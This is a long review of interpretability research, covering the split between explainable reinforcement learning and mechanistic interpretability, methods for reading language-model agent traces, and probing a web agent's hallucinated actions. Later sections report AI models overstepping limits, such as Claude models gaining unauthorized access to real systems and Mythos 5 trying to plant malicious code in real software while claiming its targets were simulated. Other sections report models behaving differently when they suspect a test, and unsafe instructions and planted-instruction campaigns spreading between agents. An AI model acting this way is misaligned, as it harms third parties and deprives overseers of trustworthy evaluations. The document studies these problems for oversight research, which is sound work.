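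By 2026, some interpretability researchers thought their field had too rarely asked whether its findings were useful. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026), Orgad, Barez and colleagues, including Saphra and Wiegreffe, argued that researchers should judge their work by the decisions it makes possible outside interpretability, such as how to correct a model or when to trust it. At a 2025 workshop on this subject, 21.8% of submitted papers had at least one reviewer who judged the work insufficiently actionable.

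Orgad and colleagues accused researchers of "grading on a curve" by comparing interpretability methods only with each other. They wanted comparisons with ordinary alternatives, such as rewriting the prompt or training the model further. In AxBench, a benchmark they cite, these alternatives often beat interpretability methods at steering a language model's behaviour. This seriously weakens the case for using sparse autoencoders to control models, but it matters less for their value as explanations, because a prompt can change what a model does without revealing why.

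David Bau, an interpretability researcher, defends work driven by curiosity because nobody knows in advance which techniques will prove useful. Research on induction heads supports this view, since Orgad and colleagues say it directly influenced the design of Mamba, a later type of language model. They accept that exploratory work is necessary but want researchers to track whether it eventually leads to anything. Aghzal and colleagues adopt part of this standard in their study of web agents, where "explaining" a failure includes finding something that helps to fix it.

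Gyevnar and Towers had also called for "actionability" in 2025, but they defined it as an explanation's ability to affect human behaviour. A persuasive falsehood can do that too, so they wanted tasks with right answers. Orgad and colleagues' criteria include whether an explanation is faithful to the model, whether people understand it, and whether they perform better with it. The manager's diagram would fail these criteria because people wouldn't understand it, as would the false sentence about the cart, which isn't faithful to the model.

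## Why the two literatures rarely met

Explainable reinforcement learning and mechanistic interpretability may have stayed apart because they had different standards of proof, but they also differed in the systems they studied, their audiences, their funders and where they published. Timing may have mattered too, because mechanistic researchers turned to language models just as their methods for finding circuits matured. Documents from the time support each explanation to some degree. Hardly any of them record why a researcher did not read or cite something, so most claims about causes are inferences.

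### What the surveys cite

No published study seems to have mapped the citations between the two fields, but two surveys allow a small check. One is the 2022 survey of explainable reinforcement learning by Milani and colleagues, and the other is *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) by Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, who include researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities. Each survey's reference list was searched by name for central works from the other field.

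| Survey | References checked | Works to look for | Number found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable reinforcement learning, 2022 | All 71 | Papers on circuits; Hilton and colleagues' study of CoinRun | 0 |
| Mechanistic interpretability, 2025 | Alphabetically, from A to Hollinsworth | Works by Amir, Atrey, Greydanus, Hayes and Shah, and Heuillet | 0 |

Amir led the work on HIGHLIGHTS, Atrey the work on testing saliency maps, and Greydanus the work on blur maps. Hayes and Shah developed an early method for robots to describe their own policies in words, and Heuillet and colleagues wrote an earlier survey of the field. The same part of the 2025 list does include the CoinRun study and one by Forde and colleagues on an AlphaZero agent that plays the board game Hex. So Sharkey and colleagues knew of research on the insides of game-playing agents, but this part of their list does not include the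 best-known work on explaining such agents.

Circuits in language models fall outside the scope of a survey of reinforcement learning. The survey by Milani and colleagues also omits the CoinRun study, which is stronger evidence of a divide between the fields, because Hilton and colleagues had set out to interpret a reinforcement-learning agent and had published their results in a journal two years earlier. But Milani and colleagues presented 49 works as a representative sample of 92 candidates, and the CoinRun study may have been among the other 43. Their sample also included Zahavy and colleagues' maps of an Atari network's activations, so they had no objection in principle to research on a network's internals.

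### Rules that keep work out

Milani and colleagues considered only published papers that named explainability or interpretability as a goal and dealt with a single agent. Until mid-2023, mechanistic interpretability researchers shared most of their results on forums, so the publication requirement would have excluded much of their work even if it had concerned agents. The requirement was not very strict, however, since the sample includes a master's thesis and a technical report.

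Saulières searched more widely, starting from 12 earlier surveys, following their citations, and then searching Google Scholar for "Reinforcement Learning" and words such as "Explainable", "Interpretable" and "Transparent". The search covered papers up to 2024, regardless of how often they had been cited. It could have found a mechanistic study of an agent if the study used one of these words, but a researcher who starts from earlier surveys will still tend to miss the papers those surveys missed.

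*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) covers language models and other transformers, including models that control robots, and includes other designs only when they are relevant to the methods. Its rules exclude "purely surface-level explanations" and "black-box perturbations". A blur map is a black-box perturbation, because it is made by changing the screen and measuring the output. HIGHLIGHTS would probably count as surface-level, since it selects clips without examining the network's computations.

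These rules appeared after the two fields had formed, so they cannot have caused the original separation. They could help preserve it, because newcomers often learn a field from its surveys and guides. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that popular introductions to mechanistic interpretability often begin their account of research on language models in 2021 or 2022. By then, most of the best-known methods for explaining game-playing agents were at least two years old.

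Academic databases would not have helped much either. *Unboxing the Black Box* reports that Web of Science, a large index of research, listed 934 publications on "explainable artificial intelligence" for 2022 and three on "mechanistic interpretability". For 2024 the numbers were 1,963 and 23. These counts leave out blogs, forums and papers that use other terms for the same subject, so they are a poor measure of how much mechanistic research existed. But they show how little of it a search for "mechanistic interpretability" would have found.

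### Explanations for people who are not experts

Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues, who worked on game-playing agents, distinguished between the two kinds of research in *Rationalization* (2018), two years before Olah's group published its first paper on circuits. They wrote that studies of neural networks had mainly offered "interpretability for experts on non-sequential problems". They used "explanation" for ordinary-language accounts of systems that make a series of decisions, and expected these accounts to be most useful to people who operate such systems but are not AI specialists.

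Their own method shows how far this aim could lead from the network. It produced spoken-style reasons for an agent's moves in Frogger:

1. Twelve people played the game while thinking aloud, which gave 225 pairs of a move and a remark.
2. The researchers wrote a set of rules that generated similar remarks for any situation in the game.
3. They trained a translation network to turn the state before a move, the move itself and the state after it into a remark.

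On three versions of the game, 69% to 80% of the network's remarks matched the right rule, compared with 17% to 20% for always using the most common rule. In a second experiment, people watched robots that played identically but with different commentary. The viewers found the network's remarks more satisfying than a bare announcement of the next move or a list of numbers.

The translation network's only inputs are the situation and the move, so it produces the same explanation for any two agents that make the same move in the same situation. It would explain that both delivery robots turned left because of the cart, although one of them always turns left. Ehsan and colleagues accepted this limitation. They wanted explanations like those a person controlling the agent would give, and wrote that these need not reflect how the agent decided. Users who needed a more accurate account might have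 to combine these explanations with other methods.

This work offered little to a researcher who wanted to reverse-engineer a network, which supports the idea that different audiences kept the fields apart. But Milani and colleagues criticized the same method, warning that plausible explanations with no basis in the agent's decision process could create unfounded trust. User studies were also rare in the papers they surveyed. If concern for operators had guided the field, more researchers would have tested their explanations on people. In practice, many of them wrote for other researchers, as mechanistic researchers did, so the difference in audience does not explain why the two groups ignored each other.

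### Different systems and unlucky timing

The most obvious difference between the fields by 2025 was that explainable reinforcement learning largely studied small agents in games, while mechanistic interpretability largely studied large language models. Sharkey and colleagues noted that mechanistic work had concentrated on three families of models and mostly explained single time steps, such as the prediction of one token. An agent acts over many steps, so explaining one of them may not show how an early choice affected a later one.

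The difference in systems was much smaller in 2020. Mechanistic researchers were studying networks that label photographs, and most of the agents that others were trying to explain also worked from images. Cammarata and Olah, who worked on the first circuits, also worked on the CoinRun study. A difference in systems didn't usually stop researchers from borrowing methods, either. Milani and colleagues observed that a large share of the techniques in their survey came from research on classifiers. Researchers who explained agents had adopted saliency maps from image classification, so they could have adopted circuits too.

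Timing may be one reason the two literatures rarely met. Blur maps, VIPER, HIGHLIGHTS and reward decomposition all appeared between 2017 and 2019. Olah's group published its series on circuits in image networks between March 2020 and April 2021, by which time DARPA's four-year programme was almost over. Later in 2021, members of the group who had moved to Anthropic published their first results on transformers. Both fields were therefore studying image networks while circuit methods were available for little more than a year, when those methods were still new and extremely laborious.

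In their 2024 review, Bereska and Gavves urged mechanistic researchers to "expand to domains such as vision and reinforcement learning", even though the field had begun with vision four years earlier. This suggests that researchers had turned to language models and away from almost everything else, rather than singling out agents for neglect.

Timing explains the missed opportunity of 2020 and 2021 better than it explains later years. Some mechanistic interpretability researchers continued to study mazes, chess and Sokoban, so people who explained agents had further chances to adopt their methods. Yet Saulières left mechanistic interpretability off the list of neighbouring fields. The dates are well documented, but nobody seems to have recorded wanting to use circuits to explain an agent and giving up because the experts had moved on.

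### Money and meeting places

The two fields also had different funders. Milani and colleagues traced the growth of interest in explaining agents to DARPA's programme, and the US Army Research Laboratory and a Defense Department fellowship supported their survey. Mechanistic interpretability researchers received millions of dollars from charities linked to effective altruism, and Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organization, supported the work of Sharkey and colleagues.

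A grant can influence which problem researchers work on and whom they meet, but it has less influence on what they read. The army supported the 2022 survey through an agreement on cyber security, which hardly required an interest in soldiers' questions about robots. DARPA also paid several teams to look inside networks, and Saulières works at INRAE, a French public research institute unconnected to American defence funding. The sources of funding are documented, but the idea that they kept the fields apart is a guess with little evidence.

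Separate places of publication explain the separation better, though mainly in one direction. Someone who followed only conferences and journals before mid-2023 would have missed most mechanistic research, but mechanistic researchers had no such difficulty finding work on agents. The 2022 survey cites 16 studies of how to explain or interpret agents from NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, the three leading general conferences on machine learning. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, mechanistic researchers prefer such general conferences to specialized meetings on language. Greydanus and colleagues presented their blur maps at ICML in 2018, and Atrey and colleagues presented their tests of saliency maps at ICLR in 2020.

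Publishing in journals has not brought the fields together either. *Open Problems* appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025, and Saulières' survey appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2026. Ofra Amir, who helped to found policy summarization, was the editor in charge of his paper. She was well qualified to judge a survey of explainable reinforcement learning, but an editor from within a field is less likely than an outsider to notice which neighbouring fields a survey omits.

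### Shared doubts about saliency maps

Mechanistic researchers cited standards of proof as a reason to keep their distance. Olah wanted to distinguish circuits from saliency maps, and Bereska and Gavves likened the shift towards mechanistic methods to psychology's move from behaviourism, which studied only what people do, to neuroscience. They thought black-box methods were practical but gave little insight into how a model decides or what causes its behaviour. Someone who held this view could reasonably have skipped research that judged explanations by whether users liked them.

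But researchers who explained agents shared many of these doubts. Milani and colleagues endorsed Atrey and colleagues' criticism of saliency maps, wanted explanations to reflect the agent's real decision process, and cautioned against causal wording for methods that show only correlations. Mechanistic researchers made similar demands of each other. Atrey and colleagues' paper would have been useful evidence for Olah's argument, yet it is missing from the entries from A to Hollinsworth in the 2025 list by Sharkey and colleagues.

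The methods also became less distinct. By 2024, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, mechanistic researchers had adopted gradient-based attribution, the family of techniques behind many saliency maps. A difference in standards can explain why the community formed around a new name, but not why people with similar worries about the same methods didn't cite each other.

### Casper's charge and the replies

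In 2023 Stephen Casper, an interpretability researcher who later co-authored *Open Problems*, argued that people who studied interpretability for AI safety had cut themselves off from outside research. Most of them worked in a few places and knew each other personally. Casper had often heard them advise newcomers to start a project instead of reading much of the literature. He had recently co-written a survey of research on the insides of neural networks. Of its 21 subsections on methods, only one was about circuits, and only four relied significantly on work from the safety community.

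One of Casper's examples was superposition, the overlapping of features in a network. Other researchers had been studying "entangled" representations since at least 2012, and a 2016 paper had already applied the term "superposition" to the several meanings of a word. In Casper's view, Olah's group barely engaged with this work in 2020, though one of its later papers engaged with it much more thoroughly. The new vocabulary made it easy for two sets of researchers to work on the same problem without noticing.

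Program synthesis is another example. Casper argued that finding a circuit is much like writing a program that does what the network does, and that other fields had long studied how to generate such programs automatically. He cited three papers on turning networks into programs or learning programs in their place, and thought some work of this kind was advancing safety researchers' goals faster than they were. Saulières' survey covers all three as explainable reinforcement learning. One, by Verma, Murali and colleagues, describes a method that searches for a readable program that acts as much like a trained network as possible.

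This is the clearest sign that someone in the safety community saw a connection and thought others had missed it. However, Casper probably overstated how much these programs could replace circuits. A program that copies a network's actions may produce them differently. VIPER's tree for Pong, for example, had a fault that its network did not. Casper also acknowledged that such methods had not yet scaled up or proved useful for many practical problems.

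One reader had seen the same neglect of outside work in safety research on inverse reinforcement learning, and suggested another example, a series of papers on testing whether a simple causal model matches a network. Another thought it far too strong to call circuits research a reinvention of program synthesis, and argued that close study of small mechanisms can prove useful in unpredictable ways. Casper replied that this was plausible but vague, and that after six years, circuits research should be leading to competitive practical tools. A third reader objected that reinventing an idea can be valuable in itself, and Casper asked them to explain why.

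The exchange shows what some safety researchers thought of their own community. It is weaker evidence about explainable reinforcement learning, because most of Casper's examples came from other areas. Advice to read less would have reduced contact with all of these areas.

### The case for specialization

Each field neglected the other. In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, the philosophers Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook complained that researchers in explainable AI had largely overlooked attempts to work out how a trained system functions as a whole. They described the usual approach as a divide-and-conquer strategy, in which a researcher identifies a user and a situation, then picks a method that suits them. This often works. LIME, for example, has helped people judge which of two classifiers is better, and other methods can show what would have to change for an algorithm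 to produce a different decision.

Their example of what this approach misses is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When someone stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, the model classified the apple as a phone. A method that marked the label as important would have been correct but would not have explained why the writing outweighed the fruit. Researchers who examined the network found neurons that respond to both images and written words, which made the mistake easy to understand and predict in other cases.

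Kästner and Crook wanted more research of this second kind, but they admitted that it may take far more time and labour. That effort is also a reason to divide the work. A manager choosing between two delivery robots would gain little from a diagram of their circuits. A researcher studying how GPT-2 completes a sentence could not use HIGHLIGHTS, because it needs Q-values, which GPT-2 does not produce. Sharkey and colleagues likewise described interpretability as three lines of research with distinct aims. A researcher who had spent years mastering one line was not necessarily wrong to leave the others alone.

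This defence applies better to methods than to findings. A mechanistic researcher didn't need to make clips of Pac-Man, but could have learned from Amir and Amir's study that people who see a few selected examples may not realize what the selection leaves out. The same risk arises when a researcher labels a sparse autoencoder's feature from the texts that activate it most. Conversely, someone who explained an agent with a saliency map could have tested the explanation by removing a feature from the network, as Hilton and colleagues did with the feature for buzzsaws.

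The defence also depends on the two fields studying different things. But once a language model uses tools over hundreds of steps, a person checking its work has to choose which few moments to look at, which is the problem HIGHLIGHTS was meant to solve.

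## Reading the traces of language-model agents, 2025 and 2026

Full Spectrum Command logged every shot in a simulated battle, but its software needed prepared sentences to explain the log to a player. A language-model agent's trace is already mostly text, and often includes the model's written reasoning before each tool call. Anyone can read it in principle, but a single trace can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long, and a large developer has millions of them.

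People read traces to audit a model before release, to monitor it in use and to investigate incidents afterwards. These are the three tasks of oversight listed in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Explaining one long run had been neglected, with only 13 works in Saulières' survey, but in 2026 several groups began working on it for language-model agents.

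### Six checks on each run

In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) compared feature attribution, an older kind of explanation, with a newer kind that checks an agent's trace against a list of rules. Feature attribution scores each part of an input by its influence on the output, as a saliency map does.

They tried attribution on two classifiers that separate job adverts in information technology from other adverts. One relied on weighted word counts and the other was a small neural network. They used LIME and a related method, SHAP, which adds a feature to every possible combination of the other features and averages the change in the output. They then altered the inputs slightly and measured how far the ranking of words changed:

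ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

Here dᵢ is the change in a word's rank and n is the number of words. If the top two of five words swap places, ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. The average ρ was 0.86 for the classifier that used word counts and 0.61 for the neural network. This measures stability rather than faithfulness, since a method that always put the same irrelevant word first could score 1.

The agents had harder tasks. In TAU-bench Airline, o4-mini handled 50 requests from airline customers, such as requests to change a booking. In AssistantBench, GPT-4.1 did 33 research tasks on the web. Both models date from April 2025 and are much weaker than those of late 2026. GPT-5 then read each trace through Docent, a tool for analysing agents' logs, and judged whether the agent had broken each of six rules. GPT-5 was not given the outcome of the run. The results for the airline tasks were as follows.

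| Problem that GPT-5 looked for | Share of failed runs | Share of successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Losing track of the state of the task | 52.6% | 19.4% |
| Acting against the user's request | 63.2% | 41.9% |
| Departing from a coherent plan | 21.1% | 12.9% |
| Choosing an unsuitable tool | 26.3% | 29.0% |
| Missing an error or failing to recover from it | 68.4% | 67.7% |
| Using a tool incorrectly | 31.6% | 45.2% |

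State-tracking errors, such as acting on a booking that the agent has already cancelled, were 2.7 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones. The agent succeeded in 37.5% of the runs with such an error and 73.5% of those without one.

The paper's abstract says that these errors reduce the chance of success, but a correlation can't establish that. A complicated request could cause both the error and the failure. GPT-5 may also have been more likely to flag errors when a trace showed that the run was going badly. A stronger test would correct the agent's record at the step where it went wrong, rerun the rest of the task and check whether it now succeeds. Debrief did something similar in 1994 when it changed one fact and reran a pilot's decision. Chaduvula and colleagues accept that their evidence is mainly correlational, and leave such interventions to later work.

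The sample is also small. The percentages correspond to 10 of 19 failed runs and 6 of 31 successful ones, although the paper elsewhere counts 22 failures and 28 successes. Fisher's exact test on the first set of counts gives p = 0.03. With six rules to check, there is roughly a 15% chance that at least one would show a link this strong by luck.

The same link did not appear on AssistantBench. The agent completed two of the 33 tasks, and GPT-5 found a state-tracking error in one of those two and in 45% of the failures. It found unsuitable tools in 15 of the 31 failures and in neither success, and the paper treats this kind of mistake as decisive. But if tool choice had nothing to do with success, there would still be a 29% chance that neither successful run had this problem.

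Incorrect tool use was more common in the successful airline runs than in the failed ones. Chaduvula and colleagues suggest that the mistakes were often minor, perhaps made while attempting something more complex. A reader who stops at the first visible mistake in a failed trace could therefore blame the wrong step.

Finally, they trained a simple statistical model to predict success from GPT-5's six answers, and used SHAP to rank the answers by influence. Acting against the request ranked first and state tracking second. They concluded that attribution can summarize many runs but can't find what went wrong in a particular one. The experiment supports this conclusion for the statistical model, but they never applied SHAP to o4-mini itself. Attribution might still identify which earlier text led the agent to a wrong tool call.

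### Comparing actions with evidence

In *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026) aimed for explanations that people without technical knowledge could use. Their framework divides the user's request into separate requirements. At each step, it checks whether the agent's next action treats a requirement as settled, and whether anything in the log supports this.

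Suppose a user asks which of two films came out first. The agent looks up the first film, finds its 1994 release date, and names it as the answer without looking up the second. The framework would record the first two rows below. The third row shows what the framework would record if the agent had found the second film's date but then searched for it again.

| Requirement | Agent acts as if settled | Its own text supports this | A tool result supports this | Label |
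|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of first film | Yes | No | Yes | Externally grounded |
| Date of second film | Yes | No | No | Ungrounded |
| Date of second film, after a needless search | No | No | Yes | Missed external evidence |

A language model proposes the entries and must cite the passage in the trace that supports each "yes". An ordinary program then discards entries with invalid references and assigns the labels by fixed rules. A language model turns the resulting report into a short narrative and is allowed to mention only what the report contains. Something labelled "ungrounded" may still be correct, since the agent may have learned the second film's date in training.

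Vineis and colleagues applied the framework to 548 traces of agents that answered questions. A human annotator filled in the same kind of report for 32 of these traces. The framework's reports scored 0.816 on average, where 1 means that they correctly reproduced every entry in the annotator's report. When a language model filled in the whole report at once, the score was 0.061. One wrong detail made an entry count as an error, so the low score does not mean that the reports written at once were almost entirely false. Both methods used the same language model, so the gap is good evidence that dividing up the work and checking the references improved the reports.

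The framework, which can explain only what the log contains, scored lower, at 0.644, on traces from an agent that logged mainly its own reasoning and no explicit tool calls.

### A language model as judge

Chaduvula and colleagues' results depend on GPT-5's judgement, which they did not compare with people's. Vineis and colleagues compared a human evaluator's judgements with those of another model, Muse Spark. Of 23 narratives that a language model had written directly from traces, the human approved of 22% overall and Muse Spark approved of 83%. Across all types of narrative, the human rated 33 as poor, and Muse Spark rated only 11 of those as poor.

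The model did better when it could compare a narrative with the framework's report, catching 14 of the 16 narratives that the human had found unfaithful to the trace. However, it also rejected about 20 that the human had accepted. A model judge therefore seems more reliable at checking a text against prepared evidence than at deciding whether an explanation is good. This does not show how accurate GPT-5 was on the airline tasks, where the question and the model were different. When AISI used an automated monitor to look for cheating in its own tests, it treated the counts as lower bounds because the monitor might have missed some cases.

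Vineis and colleagues wrote for end users, but their human evaluators rated the narratives without using them to predict an agent's behaviour or decide whether to trust it.

### The case for explaining whole systems

*Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) criticises methods that explain an agent one part at a time. Its main example is SHAP, which requires measuring how well every combination of parts performs. An agent with separate parts for perception, planning, reasoning and tool use has 2⁴ = 16 combinations. If only the complete agent can do the task, SHAP gives each part a quarter of the credit, which doesn't help someone find the faulty part.

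A second difficulty is that a mistake may cause a failure only several steps later. An agent may misread something, reason from the misreading, choose the wrong tool and only then fail. An accurate explanation of the last action could still leave out where the failure began. The available explanations are also hard to combine, because a saliency map marks pixels, attention weights mark words and a log lists actions, with no common scale for deciding which part was at fault.

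Zhu and colleagues propose tools that trace causes across steps, and want researchers to judge the tools by whether they help people predict, prevent and diagnose failures. Doshi-Velez and Kim had asked for tests on real tasks for much the same reason. The paper contains no experiment, so it does not show that such tools would work. Zhu and colleagues suggest testing them by building systems with known faults and checking whether an explanation leads people to those faults.

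Its case against SHAP is convincing for parts that can't work alone, but weaker for the text an agent reads, because a researcher can delete one sentence from the agent's context and the agent will still act. Zhu and colleagues object that SHAP scores for thousands of words rarely add up to a reason a person can understand.

### Choosing what to read

Someone has to choose the traces before using any of these methods. HIGHLIGHTS used Q-values to select clips, but a language-model agent normally has none. A researcher could instead estimate how much a step matters by restarting the run from that step with different actions. With a 40-step run, trying two alternatives ten times each at every step takes 800 more runs. Some actions, such as sending an email, also can't be undone.

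What Docent shows depends on the user's question. *Introducing Docent* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), from the research organization Transluce, presented it as a way to find broken tasks, faults in the software around a model and unexpected behaviour within minutes. A user can ask in plain language why an agent keeps failing a test. For such questions, Transluce recommends having a model identify the main failure in each trace, grouping similar failures, and dividing the groups until each is specific enough for a developer to fix. Like the diverse version of HIGHLIGHTS, this method tries to avoid showing the same thing twice. But a search that starts from failures leaves out runs in which an agent reached its goal by breaking a rule, and these may matter more to an overseer than to a developer.

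According to Transluce, Docent can also turn a vague description such as "cheating" into a detailed procedure that a model judge applies to every trace. Sarah Schwettmann, one of Docent's creators, warned in the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* that even people find it hard to agree on what counts as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Two teams that write different rules could therefore find different rates of sycophancy in the same traces. AISI advises analysts to read at least a few traces themselves before using a model to search the rest. They might choose these by length, for example, or by whether the agent succeeded.

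The largest search described so far shows how much the selection of transcripts matters. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. The company's first search, which used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts, found three of the cases. It missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth.

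Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic filter looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged, about 2% of the total. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. That is good evidence about this kind of incident, but the filter could easily miss misbehaviour that did not involve the internet. Claude was also reviewing the work of other Claude models and might share their blind spots, much as HIGHLIGHTS could overlook a danger that the agent had misjudged.

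### Old problems, few citations

Policy summaries and trace analysis both depend on who the explanation is for. Docent mainly serves developers and evaluators, while Vineis and colleagues wrote for end users. Zhu and colleagues add that experts may have their own biases, citing a study by Han and colleagues in which experts tended to trust explanations that matched their existing beliefs.

Neither approach can show what an agent would do in a situation that never came up, and even situations that do come up may produce bad behaviour only sometimes. In July 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and in nine of 43 runs it took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*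 (2026). At that rate, there is a 31% chance that five runs would include no such actions.

The new papers could have drawn on earlier research on these problems, but hardly did so.

| Paper | Policy summaries it cites | Other work on explaining reinforcement-learning agents | Work on circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | None | One survey | None |
| Chaduvula and colleagues | None | One study of SHAP | Several papers, including *Zoom In* |
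| Vineis and colleagues | None | None | None |

Vineis and colleagues say in a footnote that some of their solutions might apply to reinforcement-learning agents, but that they concentrate on language models. They do cite a 2026 paper led by Upol Ehsan, who had earlier generated plausible reasons for the moves of a Frogger agent. Ehsan and colleagues warn in the later paper that a model's written reasoning can create an illusion of explanation.

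Most of the older methods would not have worked on these agents, but the findings about people would still have been useful. For instance, participants in Amir and Amir's study chose better with some summaries than with others but were no more confident, so a reader's confidence in a Docent report is probably a poor guide to its accuracy.

### When the written reasons are wrong

Debrief had to run experiments to find a simulated pilot's reasons, while a language-model agent often writes its reasons down. But the model generates this text as it does any other, and the text may leave out what influenced the action. Zhu and colleagues cite experiments by Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) in which reasoning models mentioned the factors that had influenced their answers in only 25% to 39% of cases. Newer models also give unreliable reasons.

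In the most serious run of the original exercise, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into software maintained by a real person. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) later recreated the exercise in a simulation, described in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They studied what the model did, what it wrote while doing it, and its answers to their questions about the limits of the exercise.

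Mythos 5 often wrote that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. This could be an honest mistake, but the model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Either the belief it stated when questioned did not guide its actions, or being questioned changed how it assessed the situation. Either way, an investigator who relied on its answers would have expected the wrong behaviour. Models from other developers behaved similarly, though the problem was especially pronounced in Mythos 5.

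Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful actions as important evidence even when the model wrote that nobody real was involved. This gives more weight to the tool calls and their results, which are usually a reliable record of what happened. The reasoning is further behaviour that needs explaining.

### Agents that suspect a test

An overseer usually reads traces from tests to predict what a model will do in real use. This prediction is less reliable if the model can tell a test from real use. Apollo Research (2026) reports that the written reasoning of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta has included speculation that they might be in a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which draws on AISI's tests of models before release, reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

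A model that considers whether it is being tested may not believe that it is, and even if it does, it may behave as it would have anyway. In its audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic tried to measure the effect on behaviour more closely by using information from inside the model. Awareness of a test appeared to influence a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. The blogger cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objected that the company had said little about how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

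Mythos 5 took harmful actions while writing that its targets were simulated, so a model may behave worse when it thinks that nothing is real. People usually worry about the opposite effect, that a model will behave better when it suspects a test and make the results too reassuring. Running the same tasks with and without signs of a test would help to separate these effects, but only if the version without them is realistic enough to convince the model.

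Evaluators often learn from a model's written reasoning that it suspects a test, and Apollo Research expects more capable models to be better at concealing such suspicions. A trace that never mentions a test is therefore weak evidence that the model thought the situation was real. In AISI's tests, two earlier Claude models did not spontaneously try to sabotage safety research, but AISI could not rule out that they had behaved differently because they knew they were being tested.

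### Habits that spread between agents

Other agents can also change an agent's behaviour. *Conversable Complexity* (Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Shapira and colleagues of six agents that ran on separate virtual machines and communicated by chat and email. Text files held each agent's identity, routines and memories. The software repeatedly fed these files to the model, and they could change during a run. The agents passed useful procedures to each other, but unsafe instructions and destructive behaviour also spread among them. These were individual cases, so they show that such spread can happen but not how often.

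Agents also influence each other outside experiments. Gautam and colleagues compiled a dataset covering several months and millions of interactions on Moltbook, a social platform populated mainly by AI agents. It documents spam and campaigns to plant instructions in text that other agents read. In some discussions, other agents corrected the behaviour without anyone coordinating them.

Najarro and colleagues are still hopeful about understanding groups of agents. They argue that such groups are unusually easy to inspect because the agents communicate in ordinary language, so a researcher can follow an idea from one agent to the next. They recommend combining agents' accounts of themselves, which can be misleading, with other evidence, including the files that agents leave behind and measurements from inside the models.

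This changes which traces an overseer should read together. If an agent picks up an unsafe instruction from another agent, its own trace may show the harmful action but not where the instruction came from, unless the log includes the messages and memory files the agent read. Tests of one agent at a time cannot reveal this kind of spread.

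## Looking inside language-model agents, 2025 and 2026

Even a complete trace, with every message and memory file, shows only what an agent read and what it did next. To find out how the model chose that action, researchers have to examine its activations, as they did with agents that play chess and Sokoban. In November 2026, Aghzal and colleagues tried this on an agent that browses real websites. They chose a mistake that is easy to recognize, so their study is a fair test of whether methods developed on single sentences also work on agents.

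### A web agent that invents buttons

One of the agent's tasks was to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the website of the car dealer CarMax. At each step, a program gave the model the task, a simplified version of the page, up to three of its earlier steps and a list of the available actions. The model had to write one sentence of reasoning and then pick an action from the list. It could have clicked "Shop", but it tried to type into a search box that was not on the list.

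Aghzal and colleagues counted every action missing from the list as a hallucination. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024 with public weights, and collected 300 runs of up to ten steps each. Of the 2,071 actions, 32.6% were hallucinations. Most of the invented elements had names such as "Search", "Explore" or "Find". To see how these names arose, the researchers converted the activations of intermediate layers into the words the model would have written if it had stopped there. In the hallucinated cases, the later layers produced words like "Search", often after producing the Chinese equivalent. The model had apparently settled on a general plan that did not fit the page.

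The model is far weaker than those of late 2026, but other models make the same mistake. In an earlier study, Aghzal and two of the same colleagues found that even leading models limited to clicking, scrolling, typing or hovering name elements that do not exist.

### Predicting and correcting the mistake

The researchers trained probes on 1,433 actions and tested them on 356 actions from other runs. The best probe at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, reached an AUC of 0.80, meaning it had an 80% chance of scoring a randomly chosen hallucination higher than a randomly chosen valid action. Guessing would give 50%.

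Aghzal and colleagues concluded that the model is committed to a hallucination before it starts to write. However, the probe may have learned to recognize pages on which this model often makes mistakes, such as pages without a search box. It could then predict those mistakes even if the model had not yet committed to an action.

To test whether the probe's direction affects behaviour, they added it to the activations:

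h′ = h + αv

Here h is the vector of activations, v is the direction that moves the probe's prediction from "hallucinated" towards "valid", and α sets the strength. The method worked best in layer 17, at the point where the model starts to identify the page element. The researchers then tried the same direction on prompts that gave the actions as a numbered list instead of in JSON, a standard data format.

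| Strength α | Hallucinations fixed | Valid actions broken | Fixed in the new format | Broken in the new format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43.9% | 0.0% | 19.4% | 0.0% |
| 20 | 75.6% | 3.1% | 41.9% | 2.3% |
| 40 | 85.4% | 7.0% | 58.1% | 7.0% |

At a strength of 80, steering fixed nothing and broke 96.9% of the valid actions. At the end of the prompt, the best setting fixed only 41.5% and broke 10.8%, which is consistent with the model not having fully settled on an action by that point.

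If the agent takes 1,000 actions, about 326 will be hallucinations. Steering at a strength of 40 would leave about 48 of them and create about 47 new ones, for a total of 95. In the new format, the total would be about 184, assuming the agent hallucinates equally often without steering. These estimates are rough because the percentages appear to come from only 41 hallucinations in the original format and 31 in the new one. The 85.4% result is also the best of 30 combinations of position, layer and strength.

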